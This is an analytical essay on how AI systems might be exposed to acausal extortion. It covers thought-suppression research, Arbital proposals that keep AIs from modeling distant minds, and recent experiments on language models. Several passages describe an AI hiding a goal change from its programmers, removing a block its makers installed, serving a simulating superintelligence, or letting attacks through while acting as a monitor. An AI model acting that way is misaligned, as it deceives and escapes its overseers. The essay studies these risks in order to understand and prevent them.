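Therapists have mostly discouraged thought suppression. Exposure therapy, which deliberately brings up the distressing thought until it loses its force, is a recommended first treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder and post-traumatic stress. According to Niczyporuk, suppression appears not to work for patients with these conditions. But Mamat, Levy and Bayley (2024), in *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing*, trace part of the profession's distaste for suppression to old disputes about psychoanalysis and "recovered" memories.

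Questionnaire studies that link thought suppression to depression and anxiety are also weak evidence against suppression. The most widely used questionnaire measures both attempts to suppress thoughts and how often unwanted thoughts intrude. When researchers separate the two, the intrusions mostly account for the link.

A middle course is to postpone the worry. Some therapists have patients put off worrying until a set time and place, so they interrupt the thought whenever it comes up before then. Someone afraid of extortion may find this easier to keep up than a permanent ban, and it resembles the postponement that Kokotajlo recommends for AIs.

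### Whether there is anything to avoid

Failing to suppress the thought of an extorter is different from modeling one. A white bear comes to mind in an instant, whereas working out what a particular agent would do takes information and sustained effort. A person who can't stop thinking of an extorter can still decline to model it, just as she can leave a crossword unfinished even if it stays on her mind.

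By the test used earlier, frightening images alone give an extorter no motive, so suppressing them doesn't take a motive away. Suppressing them may still help by making the victim less likely to give in. Suppose a victim has only a vague picture of an extorter, which is in fact bluffing. If she gives in 30% of the time and loses 100 when she does, she loses 30 on average. If worrying less cut her chance of giving in to 15%, she would lose 15 on average, with no change in the extorter's behavior.

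By the same test, the defense doesn't conflict with exposure therapy. Imagining an extorter doesn't give it a motive, so a therapist can have a patient imagine one without putting the patient at risk, and can treat this fear like any other.

The 2026 post claims, to the contrary, that a person who has thought deeply enough about the basilisk can't escape by later deciding to ignore it. But how deeply someone worries matters less than what she has found out. A commenter on Raemon's essay makes the related point that understanding an exotic decision theory, even in great detail, is different from being an agent that makes decisions by it.

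If a person did have access to an extorter's code, or to an accurate summary of it, she could protect herself by not opening the file, a single act that requires no control over her thoughts. Niczyporuk doesn't count avoiding a source in advance as suppression.

If she had already read the file, suppressing the memory probably wouldn't make her ignorant again. In Mamat and Anderson's trial, participants at first remembered suppressed events less well than events they had left alone, but the difference was no longer detectable three months later. A threat with no deadline could outlast the forgetting, so she would have to rely on refusing to comply.

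Horosphere guesses that a being much more intelligent than a human could stop itself from thinking about many extortion scenarios before becoming entangled in them, though probably not all. Such a being might control its thoughts better than people do, but it would also be far more capable of the modeling that makes this control necessary.

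## Designing an AI that does not model distant minds

People seem safe from acausal extortion mainly because they can't work out what any particular extorter would do. A capable AI might be able to, so it could become a victim itself. A commenter under *worrying less about acausal extortion* worried about the time after advanced AI arrives, and had in mind both AIs that share human goals and AIs that don't. An AI could also give up much more than a frightened person's savings, because it could hand over anything that people have put it in charge of.

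Raemon's essay offers a partial reply, which is that anyone with the planet-sized brain needed to simulate an extorter would probably also know how to find trading partners that don't extort. This assumes that an agent gets better at handling threats as it gets better at modeling others. The commenter doesn't assume this, and wants developers to build AIs whose philosophical competence keeps pace with their other abilities. Until developers can do that, they may have an AI that models other minds well but handles threats badly. Yudkowsky proposes keeping such an AI from thinking about distant minds at all.

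### Four dangers

Yudkowsky's page on distant superintelligences for Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, lists four things that could go wrong if an AI tried to model alien civilizations that might contain superintelligences.

- The AI might simulate a hostile superintelligence so well that the simulation finds a way to break out.
- It might conclude that it is probably inside a simulation, and that the true causes of its experiences are whatever the superintelligence running the simulation wants them to be.
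- It might fall for blackmail. For example, it might work out that an AI devoted to making paperclips would do something terrible unless it adopted the same goal and hid the change from its programmers.
- Its model of an alien civilization might contain conscious beings, whom it could then harm. Yudkowsky calls this "mindcrime".

The simulation problem works in a similar way to the blackmail, though only the blackmail is acausal extortion. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes an AI that tries to do what its programmers want and identifies its programmers as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. Suppose a distant superintelligence runs a million copies of this AI and feeds each the same keystrokes. If the AI can't tell itself apart from the copies and thinks it is equally likely to be the original or any one of them, it will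 put the chance that its programmers are human at about one in a million. It may then start serving the superintelligence.

The superintelligence never touches the AI, so the harm comes entirely from the AI's own model of it. As with extortion, the superintelligence would rather not run any copies if the AI will believe in them anyway. A commenter argued that an AI that had wrongly predicted a hundred times that it was in a simulation ought to learn from its mistakes. The reply was that the belief might be correct. Running copies of an early AI takes few resources, so a superintelligence might do it if the AI were good at spotting bluffs. A safeguard that only corrects false beliefs would then be useless.

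Yudkowsky concluded that developers should try to design the first advanced AI so that it "just does not think about aliens, period". He meant an AI that does limited tasks for people. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* contrasts this with a "Sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own. An AI designing a solar panel doesn't need to think about superintelligences in other galaxies. A Sovereign would presumably have to think about them eventually, so the ban could only be temporary in its case.

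### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied under the Arbital page that he found the first danger, a simulated superintelligence breaking out, "really unconcerning". He thought it would matter only if speculating about aliens produced a powerful AI far more effectively than ordinary development did. If ordinary development were that slow, he expected it to fail for other reasons.

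He also argued that an AI with so much computing power would already be thinking about how to think. The main problem would then be getting it to judge its own robustness accurately, which developers have to solve anyway. Finally, he thought safety researchers should demand more evidence for worries that sound crazy. If such worries often turn out to be crazy, other AI researchers will stop listening to the valid ones.

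Yudkowsky answered that he was concerned about an AI designed to hold back. Such an AI might be intelligent enough to be extremely dangerous but use only a fraction of its abilities because of how its developers shaped its preferences. If it thought deeply about hostile superintelligences, it could end up running a process that was smaller than itself but lacked its restraint. He agreed that explaining this wouldn't be a high priority with people who already had trouble taking AI risk seriously.

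The reply deals well with Christiano's first point, because the hostile process only has to be more aggressive than the AI that runs it, not the most powerful AI in the world. Yudkowsky didn't really answer the point about robustness, which may favor Christiano in the case of extortion. In the earlier example, small differences in how often a victim gave in determined whether she attracted threats, and people can't measure such differences in themselves. Developers could run an AI through thousands of invented threats and count how often it gave in, though it might behave differently when it believed a threat was real.

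### An AI that barely understands minds

A ban on thinking about aliens would still let an AI think about extorters from Earth. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* proposes a broader restriction. A behaviorist genie is a task-directed AI that may model minds only with an approved class of simple models. The name refers to behaviorist psychologists, who avoided theories about what goes on inside people's heads.

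Such an AI could still be extremely good with material objects and technology, and might be able to invent nanotechnology. But it couldn't do much cognitive science, and would be little help in working out what people value or in improving its own design. Arbital calls this a "very severe restriction", but considers the design one of the few candidates for an AI that is safer to build and could still change the world.

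Developers could build an AI that does not model distant minds in two ways. One is to give the AI a mechanism that detects when a problem starts to involve minds and passes it to the approved models. The other is to build the AI from algorithms they fully understand, prevent it from improving itself, and deliberately leave it bad at modeling people and superintelligences. Human monitors might then approve each new subject before the AI could study it, and they would never approve distant superintelligences. Arbital warns that the monitors would need a lot of vigilance if the AI kept asking to model people in some new area once per second.

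Christiano doubted that either version would ever matter. He wrote that it would be "shocking" if people gave up so much usefulness for safety, since this would require remarkable coordination and the failure of every reasonable alternative. His objection still applies, because today's language models learn from human writing and much of their usefulness comes from working out what people mean.

He also thought that if an AI was under control only until it started thinking about people, something must be deeply wrong with it that would cause trouble one way or another. This argument is less convincing for extortion, because an AI could treat everyone it works with well and still mishandle a threat from an agent it has never met, just as an honest person may still pay a ransom.

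### An AI with a gap in its knowledge

A narrower restriction would do less damage. *Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes an AI that doesn't model one part of reality, or models it only crudely, and ideally doesn't want to know more. If the AI avoided modeling only distant superintelligences, it could still study medicine, engineering and even human psychology.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that nobody had investigated how to build such a gap so that the AI would keep it after thinking about its own design. The main problem is that most facts are connected to many others. He asks how to build an AI that predicts everything else in the world well but never learns what is in your basement. It might notice what you buy, what you throw away and how much electricity you use, and each of these is evidence about what is in the basement.

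The same problem comes up in mathematics. Suppose a mathematician must never find out whether 333 is a prime number. They would have to ignore the rule, taught in schools, that a number is divisible by 9 if its digits add up to a multiple of 9, because the digits of 333 add up to 9. They would also have to be careful about multiplying 3 by 100 + 10 + 1, because the result is 333.

### Why the AI would want to know

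Almost any goal gives an AI reasons to understand its situation, including what causes its experiences, and to avoid being shut down. Developers would like a general method for preventing such incentives, but Arbital's *Averting instrumental pressures* treats it as something they don't yet have. Without one, a ban on modeling distant minds has to hold against an AI that keeps finding new reasons to get around it.

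A forum post, *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, describes how this design could fail. Developers build an AI for a small task, such as putting two nearly identical strawberries on a plate, and block it from thinking about distant superintelligences. The AI becomes slightly smarter than its developers, then reads Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, a story in which hackers fight an opponent who may not be human. It realizes it can't assume its own makers are human and tries to check.

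While checking, the AI notices the block. Its makers probably installed the block to protect it, but a distant superintelligence posing as its makers might have done so to avoid discovery. Because the AI cares about the real humans, it feels obliged to remove the block and find out who installed it, and this motive grows stronger as its values improve.

This story is odd because the AI has to suspect distant superintelligences while being unable to think about them. A complete block would prevent the suspicion. But if the AI were only blocked from modeling particular superintelligences, it could still suspect them, and it would know the general idea from any science fiction it had read. A commenter under the Arbital page on coercion thought it "pretty futile" to stop sophisticated AIs from considering scenarios that humans can imagine. That seems right about the general idea, though an AI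 can consider a scenario without working out what any real extorter would do.

The forum post recommends making the AI able to think about extorters safely by aligning its "logical immune system". The post's author does not know how to do this and acknowledges giving only one example of how a ban could fail.

### How the AI would recognize a forbidden thought

A ban on modeling extorters requires a way to detect when a line of thought is becoming such a model. If the detector has to understand the extorter to identify it, part of the AI has already done the forbidden modeling. If the detector relies on superficial signs, it will miss some cases. For instance, an AI studying a dim star might consider whether something is blocking the light, then whether somebody built it, and then what the builders want. It isn't obvious where the detector should stop this reasoning.

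Under Arbital's standard, a detector for models of human minds would have to screen every hypothesis the AI might consider, resist attempts to find loopholes, and still let through enough harmless hypotheses for the AI to do its work. It would also have to catch models of things that people merely influence, which includes almost everything on Earth. Distant civilizations should be easier to exclude, according to Arbital, because nobody can see any aliens, so little else in the AI's picture of the world should depend on them.

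This design doesn't help against extorters that people might build. If Bob is a future program, he will be a product of the same laboratories, chips and research papers that an AI might study every day. An AI that helped with AI research could hardly avoid thinking about what future AIs would do.

Even a very good detector would make mistakes. Suppose the AI considers a new question every second, one question in 1,000 concerns a distant mind, and the detector misses one in 1,000 of those. It would miss one about every 12 days. Most misses would leave the AI with only a vague picture of the distant mind, which gives an extorter no motive to follow through. But if the threat has no deadline, the extorter needs the AI to form an accurate model only once.

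Another option is to list what the AI may think about instead of what it may not. *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces principles for building a limited AI in an emergency. They come from a story by Yudkowsky, according to *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled*. One principle is that the AI should learn only what its task requires and, where possible, keep subjects separate, so that it isn't thinking about its operators while designing a machine part. Another is that it shouldn't model other minds in accurate detail at all, which covers hostile aliens without a special rule.

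Restricting an AI to a list of permitted subjects removes the need to recognize every extorter. But somebody still has to decide whether a new question falls under one of them, and an AI that does many kinds of work needs a long list.

### Questions that lead back to the same place

Yudkowsky suspected that many simple bans would cause an AI to build something that wasn't technically a model of the basement but did the same job. AI safety researchers call this general pattern the nearest unblocked strategy. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that a restricted AI will often choose the strategy closest to the forbidden one, which may be just as dangerous.

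An AI that may not ask what Bob wants could still ask how resources will probably be distributed in the future, or which programs are likely to run on the next century's computers. Neither question mentions a mind, but if the answer depends on whether Bob punishes people who don't pay, an AI that answers correctly will know what Bob needs it to know. Avoiding the word "extorter" would not protect the AI, just as it would not protect Alice.

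Yudkowsky thought a partial ban might be good enough in practice, since the AI doesn't need perfect predictions about everything else. This is plausible for distant aliens, because ignoring them hardly affects the AI's predictions about solar panels and so gives it little reason to build a substitute model. The AI has more reason to build one as its work gets closer to the forbidden subject.

### What protects the AI if the ban fails

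The list from Yudkowsky's story includes some precautions in case the AI models an extorter anyway. One is not to give the AI a full copy of human values, because an extorter could use that copy to threaten whatever people would hate most. Like a surrogate goal, this precaution directs threats toward things that people care about less.

The list also has the AI rate outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1, where the worst outcome is no worse than the ordinary failures the AI deals with. If its plans start to depend on something with a probability below 0.0001%, it should stop and report an error. An extorter then couldn't make up for being improbable by threatening something enormous.

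The limited scale helps because it caps *L*, the loss from punishment, at 1. As in the game of Chicken, refusing is best only while the probability that the extorter is crazy is below *K*/*L*, where *K* is the loss from giving in. If giving in would ruin the task, *K* is close to 1, so the AI should refuse unless nearly every extorter is crazy.

But the extorter may ask for something that hardly affects the task. In the story, the AI's job is to fill a cauldron, and hostile aliens want it to write its solution in a way that influences its operators, which it could do while still filling the cauldron. If *K* is only 0.001, the AI would give in as soon as it thought that more than one extorter in 1,000 was crazy. Other principles on the list, such as avoiding side effects, would have to rule out the demand.

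### Whether the ban carries over to other programs

An AI that never models extorters might write a program that does, so Arbital's version with human monitors also needs limits on the AI's ability to modify itself or create other agents. Yudkowsky's story has a similar rule that everything the AI designs must have an off switch too, because an enchanted broom that people can switch off is still dangerous if it has enchanted other brooms that they can't switch off.

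An AI can more easily check that a new program has an off switch than that it will never think certain thoughts. To make sure that the program will never model Bob, the AI would have to know what a model of Bob looks like, so it would face the recognition problem again. It could refuse to build anything capable of modeling minds, but that would rule out most of the software people want.

The AI could also learn about Bob from somebody else. If an unrestricted AI reads Bob's program and accurately reports that he punishes refusals, the restricted AI knows enough to be extorted. To prevent this, the ban would also have to cover what others tell the AI.

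### Changing what the AI values

Stuart Armstrong's *Acausal trade barriers* instead proposes an AI that can think about anyone but doesn't value what it would gain from an acausal deal. Armstrong was "still quite confused by acausal trade", so he worked with a simplified case. Clippy wants paperclips and Stapley wants staples. They never interact, but they reason identically. Clippy can make either one paperclip or 10 staples, and Stapley can make either one staple or 10 paperclips. Since they will both make the same choice, each makes 10 for the other.

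Now suppose an almost certain event, *X*, switches Clippy on. If *X* doesn't happen, Clippy never runs. Armstrong replaces Clippy's original goal *p*, the number of paperclips, with

*p*′ = *p* − E(*p* | ¬*X*).

The last term is the number of paperclips Clippy would expect if it had never run. Stapley would make 10 paperclips in either case, because it can't tell whether Clippy is running. Under the new goal, the deal is worth 10 − 10 = 0 to Clippy. If each makes its own item instead, Clippy gets 1 − 0 = 1. If Stapley's goal is changed in the same way, both stop trading.

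Armstrong considered only trade, but the subtraction should also work against some threats. Suppose Bob demands something that would leave Clippy with one fewer paperclip, and destroys 10 paperclips if he predicts that Clippy would refuse.

| Clippy's goal | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −10 |
| Changed, and Bob can't tell whether Clippy is running | −1 | 0 |
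| Changed, and Bob can tell | −1 | −10 |

In the middle row, Bob would have destroyed the paperclips even if Clippy had never run, so Clippy doesn't count them as a loss and refuses, however well it understands the threat. In the last row, Bob punishes Clippy only if it is running, so the subtraction doesn't remove the loss. A commenter raised the same problem for trade with agents who can check whether the AI exists.

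This design doesn't need a detector, and Clippy can think about the Fermi paradox. It may also last longer than a ban, since an AI usually has less reason to remove one of its goals than to remove an obstacle to them. But it blocks beneficial trades along with threats. One participant in the discussion hoped that a refined version could allow some deals and block others.

The changed goal may also have side effects. A commenter worried that Clippy would replace other paperclip makers with its own subagents so that all their paperclips would count as its own work, and that it would stop caring about anything that happened after its destruction. The reply to the second worry was that *X* concerns only whether Clippy ever starts running, so its effects after its destruction still count.

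Someone also asked whether other agents could tell which goal Clippy had, and the answer was that they could estimate the probability. An estimate may not be enough, because Bob may commit himself to the threat if he wrongly believes that Clippy still has its original goal. Clippy will then refuse without regret, and Bob will destroy 10 paperclips that Clippy's makers may have wanted.

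## What experiments on current AI models show

No published experiment seems to test directly whether an AI model can decline to think about an extorter, or whether it would gain anything by doing so. A direct test would need a model that could work out what the extorter would do, an instruction not to, and a way to tell whether the model had done it anyway. It would also need an extorter that committed to punishing refusals only if the model's reasoning made that commitment worthwhile. Researchers have studied parts of this problem separately, mostly for other purposes, so the evidence is indirect.

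### Whether models reason about absent agents unprompted

Restricting an AI's thoughts about distant minds is useful only if the AI would otherwise have such thoughts. Language models sometimes use acausal reasoning without being asked to. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a 2026 research note, reproduces an example from Kimi K2.6, a language model made by Moonshot AI. In the prompt, two vendors at a one-day fair must each keep the standard price or cut it. Kimi is one vendor, and the other is another instance of Kimi reading the same information. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, but the prompt doesn't mention decision theory.

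Kimi first worked out that slashing pays more whatever the other vendor does. It then compared the situation to Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle about making a choice that someone has already predicted, and to Hofstadter's "superrationality", the reasoning behind sending C in the letter game. Kimi chose to hold because its copy would reach the same answer.

Kimi chose this style of reasoning itself, but the prompt supplied the other agent, its payoffs and the information that it was a copy. The victim of an acausal threat would have to think of the extorter and its demand without being given them, and the transcript contains no evidence that a model would try to.

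The researchers also asked two other models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which decision theory is correct, and each chose functional decision theory all 100 times. An agent that actually followed this theory could take seriously a stranger it will never meet, but it could also see the point of refusing the stranger's threats. The theory a model prefers in conversation is weak evidence of what it would do under threat.

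Acausal reasoning is also little help to a model that predicts others badly. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) is about prediction between agents that can't communicate and whose interests partly conflict. In a comment on related work, Chan says some recent models tend to think about superrationality in games, which seems to help them avoid defecting against identical copies. But a model that expects other models to reason as it does may cooperate and get nothing in return. Chan mentions some evidence that GPT-5 is vulnerable to this.

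The stalls at the fair show how such a model goes wrong. A vendor that holds loses 1 point and gives the other vendor 2, so holding is worthwhile only if it raises the chance that the other one holds by more than 50 percentage points. A copy easily meets that condition, but a different model might not. A victim makes a similar mistake if it overestimates how closely its picture of an extorter matches the real one. Like the victim with a vague picture in the earlier example, it pays extorters that were only bluffing. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may predict others much better.

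### Whether distant rewards could sway a model

In a February 2026 essay for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, Alex Mallen asks whether AIs that seek reward would respond to incentives their developers don't control. The essay doesn't report an experiment. A distant party might reinforce an AI's present actions much later, or commit to running many copies of the AI in simulations with different incentives. The second method resembles Arbital's example of the million copies. Developers control the reward fairly tightly during training, but they can't stop others from making competing offers. An AI that responded to such offers might hide its real tendencies, or let an attack through when it was supposed to be monitoring another AI.

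Mallen points out that only local pressures shaped the AI's thinking. Distant incentives will therefore probably not conflict with immediate ones, and a reward-seeking AI might follow them once the immediate ones are relatively weak. An extorter would then do best to ask for something that hardly affects the AI's task, as the aliens did when they wanted the plan for filling the cauldron written in a certain way.

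Most of these incentives are rewards, and some involve a public claim that the AI could read about, so they are not purely acausal threats. The 2026 forum post *secret loyalties likely raise remote influenceability* defines the worrying trait as responsiveness to a distant party that can "credibly" advance the AI's reward. An acausal extorter's hardest task is to be credible, since it would rather bluff than carry out its threat.

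Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) suggests that if developers can't prevent fitness-seeking motives, they should prefer AIs that respond only to incentives the developers administer. Such an AI could model an extorter in full and still have no reason to obey it. The proposal is therefore closer to refusing to obey extorters than to declining to think about them.

Models may already get some practice at modeling an evaluator that isn't in the conversation. OpenAI describes reward-seeking as a model representing its grader and acting on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model during training or a monitor once the model is in use. But a model in training can learn what the grader rewards from many scores. It gets no such feedback from an acausal extorter, so skill at earning high scores from graders may not carry over.

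### What training against a copy changed

Researchers tested whether training Kimi on certain games would make it more sympathetic to causal decision theory. They gave it 32 versions of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself and sampled 16 answers to each prompt at every training step. They scored each answer by the average points it would earn against the other 15, then made answers with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely.

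This procedure discourages cooperation. Suppose eight of the 16 answers cooperate and eight defect, with the same payoffs as at the fair. Each cooperating answer is paired with seven cooperating answers and eight defecting ones, and averages (7 − 8)/15, or about −0.07. Each defecting answer is paired with eight cooperating answers and seven defecting ones, and averages 16/15, or about 1.07. Defecting answers score above the group's average of 0.5, so training makes defection more likely. This continues until all the answers defect and score 0, although each would have scored 1 if all had cooperated.

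In a test with 1,000 samples, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct after 70 steps as it was before. The researchers also tested Kimi on 130 benchmark questions whose answers can agree with evidential decision theory, causal decision theory, both or neither. Twenty-four answers moved from evidential to causal and two moved the other way, a net switch on about a third of the questions where Kimi had originally given a purely evidential answer. Results on other questions were mixed.

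| Question | Answer counted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it irrational to cooperate with a twin? | Yes | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Does LessWrong recommend irrational behavior in the twin's dilemma? | Yes | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Which theory is better, given that most LessWrong users make the evidential choice in Newcomb's problem? | Causal | 118 of 997 | 253 of 998 |

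A victim that reasons causally is harder to extort when the extorter acts on a forecast and never observes what she does. She regards the punishment as already settled, so she keeps her money, and an extorter that foresaw this would have no reason to threaten her. But Bob, the extorter in the earlier example, checks the account. Leaving money there causes him to spare Alice, so if she reasons causally and has read his program, she pays. Training of this kind could protect a model from some extorters and make it an easier target for others.

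In a March 2026 post, Redwood Research argued that an AI that seeks reward within each training episode would probably reason causally in general. It would defect against copies of itself and go back on commitments that don't bind it, including a policy of refusing blackmail that nothing enforces. Once this AI knew that Bob would punish it for refusing, it would have no reason to keep refusing. Not reading Bob's program could therefore protect it when a resolution to refuse would not, although a resolution not to read the program isn't binding either.

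The Kimi researchers chose a simple setup to make the effect easy to observe. They consider it very unlikely that developers would train commercial models on games this close to the twin's dilemma. More ordinary training with several agents might have a similar but perhaps much weaker effect, which other training might easily override. The study didn't include a threat, so it doesn't show how the trained model would respond to one.

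### Whether a model can be kept ignorant

Developers can try to keep a model from learning something by removing the relevant text from its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), some on all the text and others on a filtered version.

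The stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A second version, used in the final stage, sent such documents to a small classifier that kept the harmless ones. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of these right, so they made two harder versions. One kept only the 868 questions that other models couldn't guess from the answer choices alone. The other had 1,076 questions and scored each answer separately, so the model couldn't compare the choices. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge and common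 sense did not noticeably decline.

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes forbidden material, to a model trained on the unfiltered text. This worked about as well as filtering at first, but the suppressed knowledge quickly returned when they trained the model further on ordinary encyclopedia text. The filtered models did not regain the knowledge after the same training. They also resisted deliberate retraining well over 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of the missing biology. According to the paper's survey of earlier work, a few hundred steps or fewer had undone existing safeguards applied after training.

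This difference matters for an AI that keeps learning while it works. Later training on something unrelated might restore its knowledge of extorters if developers had only suppressed that knowledge, rather than kept the AI from ever acquiring it.

Another weakness of the filtered models was that they could still use information supplied with a question. The researchers had the AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 further questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then gave the models each question with the passage that contained its answer. The filtered models did well because they could still understand the passage. Models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when given the passage. Combining the two methods gave the best protection overall, much as declining to think about a blackmailer and refusing to give in can support each other. But every model failed when the researchers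 both retrained it and supplied the passage.

The researchers also tried to teach the models false biology, with worse results. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the dangerous documents to make them wrong, then added the false versions to the training text. This had no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the test. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to help them guess. Developers who tried to protect an AI with misleading stories about extorters might similarly draw its attention to them.

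### Why a line of reasoning is harder to remove than a fact

Filtering training data works best on facts that a model can't derive. A model that has never read which mutations appeared in a certain laboratory experiment can only guess, but a model that knows arithmetic can work out whether 333 is prime even if the answer was filtered out.

The idea of acausal extortion is more like the second case. It requires only that agents can predict each other, that punishments influence people who foresee them, and that some agents would profit from this. Even if developers deleted every document that mentions Roko's basilisk, the training data would still contain these ideas in game theory, crime novels and news about sanctions, and a capable model might put them together.

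Kimi's transcript doesn't show whether a model would do so unaided, because Kimi mentioned Hofstadter and had evidently read about superrationality. Researchers could test this by filtering everything written about acausal reasoning out of a model's training data and then giving the model the problem of the two stalls. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were unsuitable for it because they were weak for their size and hadn't been trained to follow instructions. The paper tested them mainly on short questions, which hardly require a model to rebuild a missing argument.

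The general idea is also the less dangerous part. By the criterion used throughout, an extorter has a motive only if the victim accurately knows what the extorter would do, and such knowledge is often closer to a laboratory record than to a general idea. A model that has never seen Bob's ten million lines of code can't deduce them from crime novels. Filtering the code out of the training data would protect the model until somebody showed it the code or an accurate summary. The test with supplied passages suggests that the model would then understand what it read.

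Filtering would help least against an extorter that resembles its victim. Kimi could work out what a copy would do by making its own decision, so it didn't need any information about how the other vendor reasons. An AI facing a closely related model could predict that model's behavior in a similar way, and developers couldn't remove this ability without changing how the AI thinks about everything else.

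Some researchers have found that filtering toxic text out of training data sometimes made models easier to trick into bad behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge that comes from a few documents, but not general tendencies, which don't depend on it. They also report a conjecture that models need some understanding of bad behavior to resist it. If that applies to threats, an AI that had never read about extortion might handle its first threat badly.

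Training a model away from a line of reasoning may not remove it. After such training, Kimi called cooperation with a twin irrational in 18 of 20 samples when asked directly. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in the same dilemma, it said yes in none of 20, and its reasoning seemed to lead it to agree that cooperation is rational. The samples are few, but the difference is large. Naming a community known for the older reasoning seems to have been enough to bring it back. An AI that had learned not to reason about extorters might likewise resume if someone raised the subject in a different way.

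### Whether a model can keep a thought out when told to

Psychologists rely mostly on what people report about their thoughts, but researchers can measure some of a language model's internal activity directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with nine Claude models from Anthropic, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. Lindsey asked each model to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or while not thinking about it.

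A model's activity at each point in the sentence is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a direction in space. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, found the direction associated with the word and then measured how closely the model's activity lined up with it. Lindsey used the directions for unrelated words as a baseline.

All nine models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. But most still represented it above the baseline when told not to think about it. In 16 randomly chosen examples from Opus 4.1, the strength of the representation rose and fell sharply from one point in the sentence to the next, without an obvious pattern.

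The result resembles that of the white bear experiments. As in those experiments, the instruction names the forbidden word, so the remaining activity may come simply from reading it in the prompt. The gap between the two instructions also doesn't show that the models suppressed anything, because the instruction to think about aquariums may have increased the activity while the instruction not to think about them had little effect. Lindsey measured activity only while the model wrote the sentence, so the experiment can't show whether the thought rebounds later.

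Incentives worked about as well as instructions. The gap was very similar when Lindsey told Opus 4.1 that it would be rewarded if it thought about the word, or gave it the opposite incentive. The gap was much smaller or absent when the prompt merely said that the user often, or seldom, thinks about aquariums, and it was also small when the reward or punishment depended on the user's thoughts instead of the model's. So the models responded to more than positive or negative words near "aquariums". An extorter that punishes only those who think about it gives its victim the same kind of incentive, though the stakes in the experiment were imaginary.

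The gap was typically larger in older, weaker models than in more capable ones. In the Claude 3 models, the word's representation also stayed above the baseline in the final layer, the last processing step before output. In Opus 4.1 it had faded by then, so the model could represent the word without any effect on what it wrote. Someone who read only such a model's output could miss a forbidden thought.

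These measurements concern a single word, so they mostly address the harmless part of the problem, as the white bear experiments do. An AI could probably stop partway through modeling Bob more easily than it could clear its mind of a word it has just read. Researchers could test this by giving a model a short program and telling it to report the program's length without working out what the program does. The model's internal activity might then reveal whether it had worked out what the program does anyway.

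An AI would have to notice where its thinking was heading to stop partway through thinking about a blackmailer. In another of Lindsey's experiments, researchers added the activity pattern for a concept to a model's processing and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In a variant that gave Opus 4.1 a reason to mention some concept whether it answered yes or no, the detection rate was 18% in 50 trials.

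Suppose an AI noticed a forbidden line of thought only 20% of the time at each opportunity to stop. With one opportunity, it would complete the model of the extorter 80% of the time. If it then gave in to 20% of real threats, its overall probability of giving in would be 16%, well above the earlier threshold of about 4.8%. It would need seven independent opportunities to get below the threshold, which would bring the probability to about 4.2%. Real opportunities would hardly be independent, since an AI that missed the first signs might miss later ones for the same reason. But an AI's own reasoning may be easier to notice than an artificial injection, especially if the AI writes it out.

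Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with "think" and "don't think" in 2026. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) continues the work on noticing injected thoughts. Its prompt tells the model that a thought will be injected in half of the trials, and a correct answer must identify the injected word or something closely related. Both studies examine thoughts that researchers inserted, but an AI avoiding extorters would have to notice a thought that seemed like an ordinary step in its own work.
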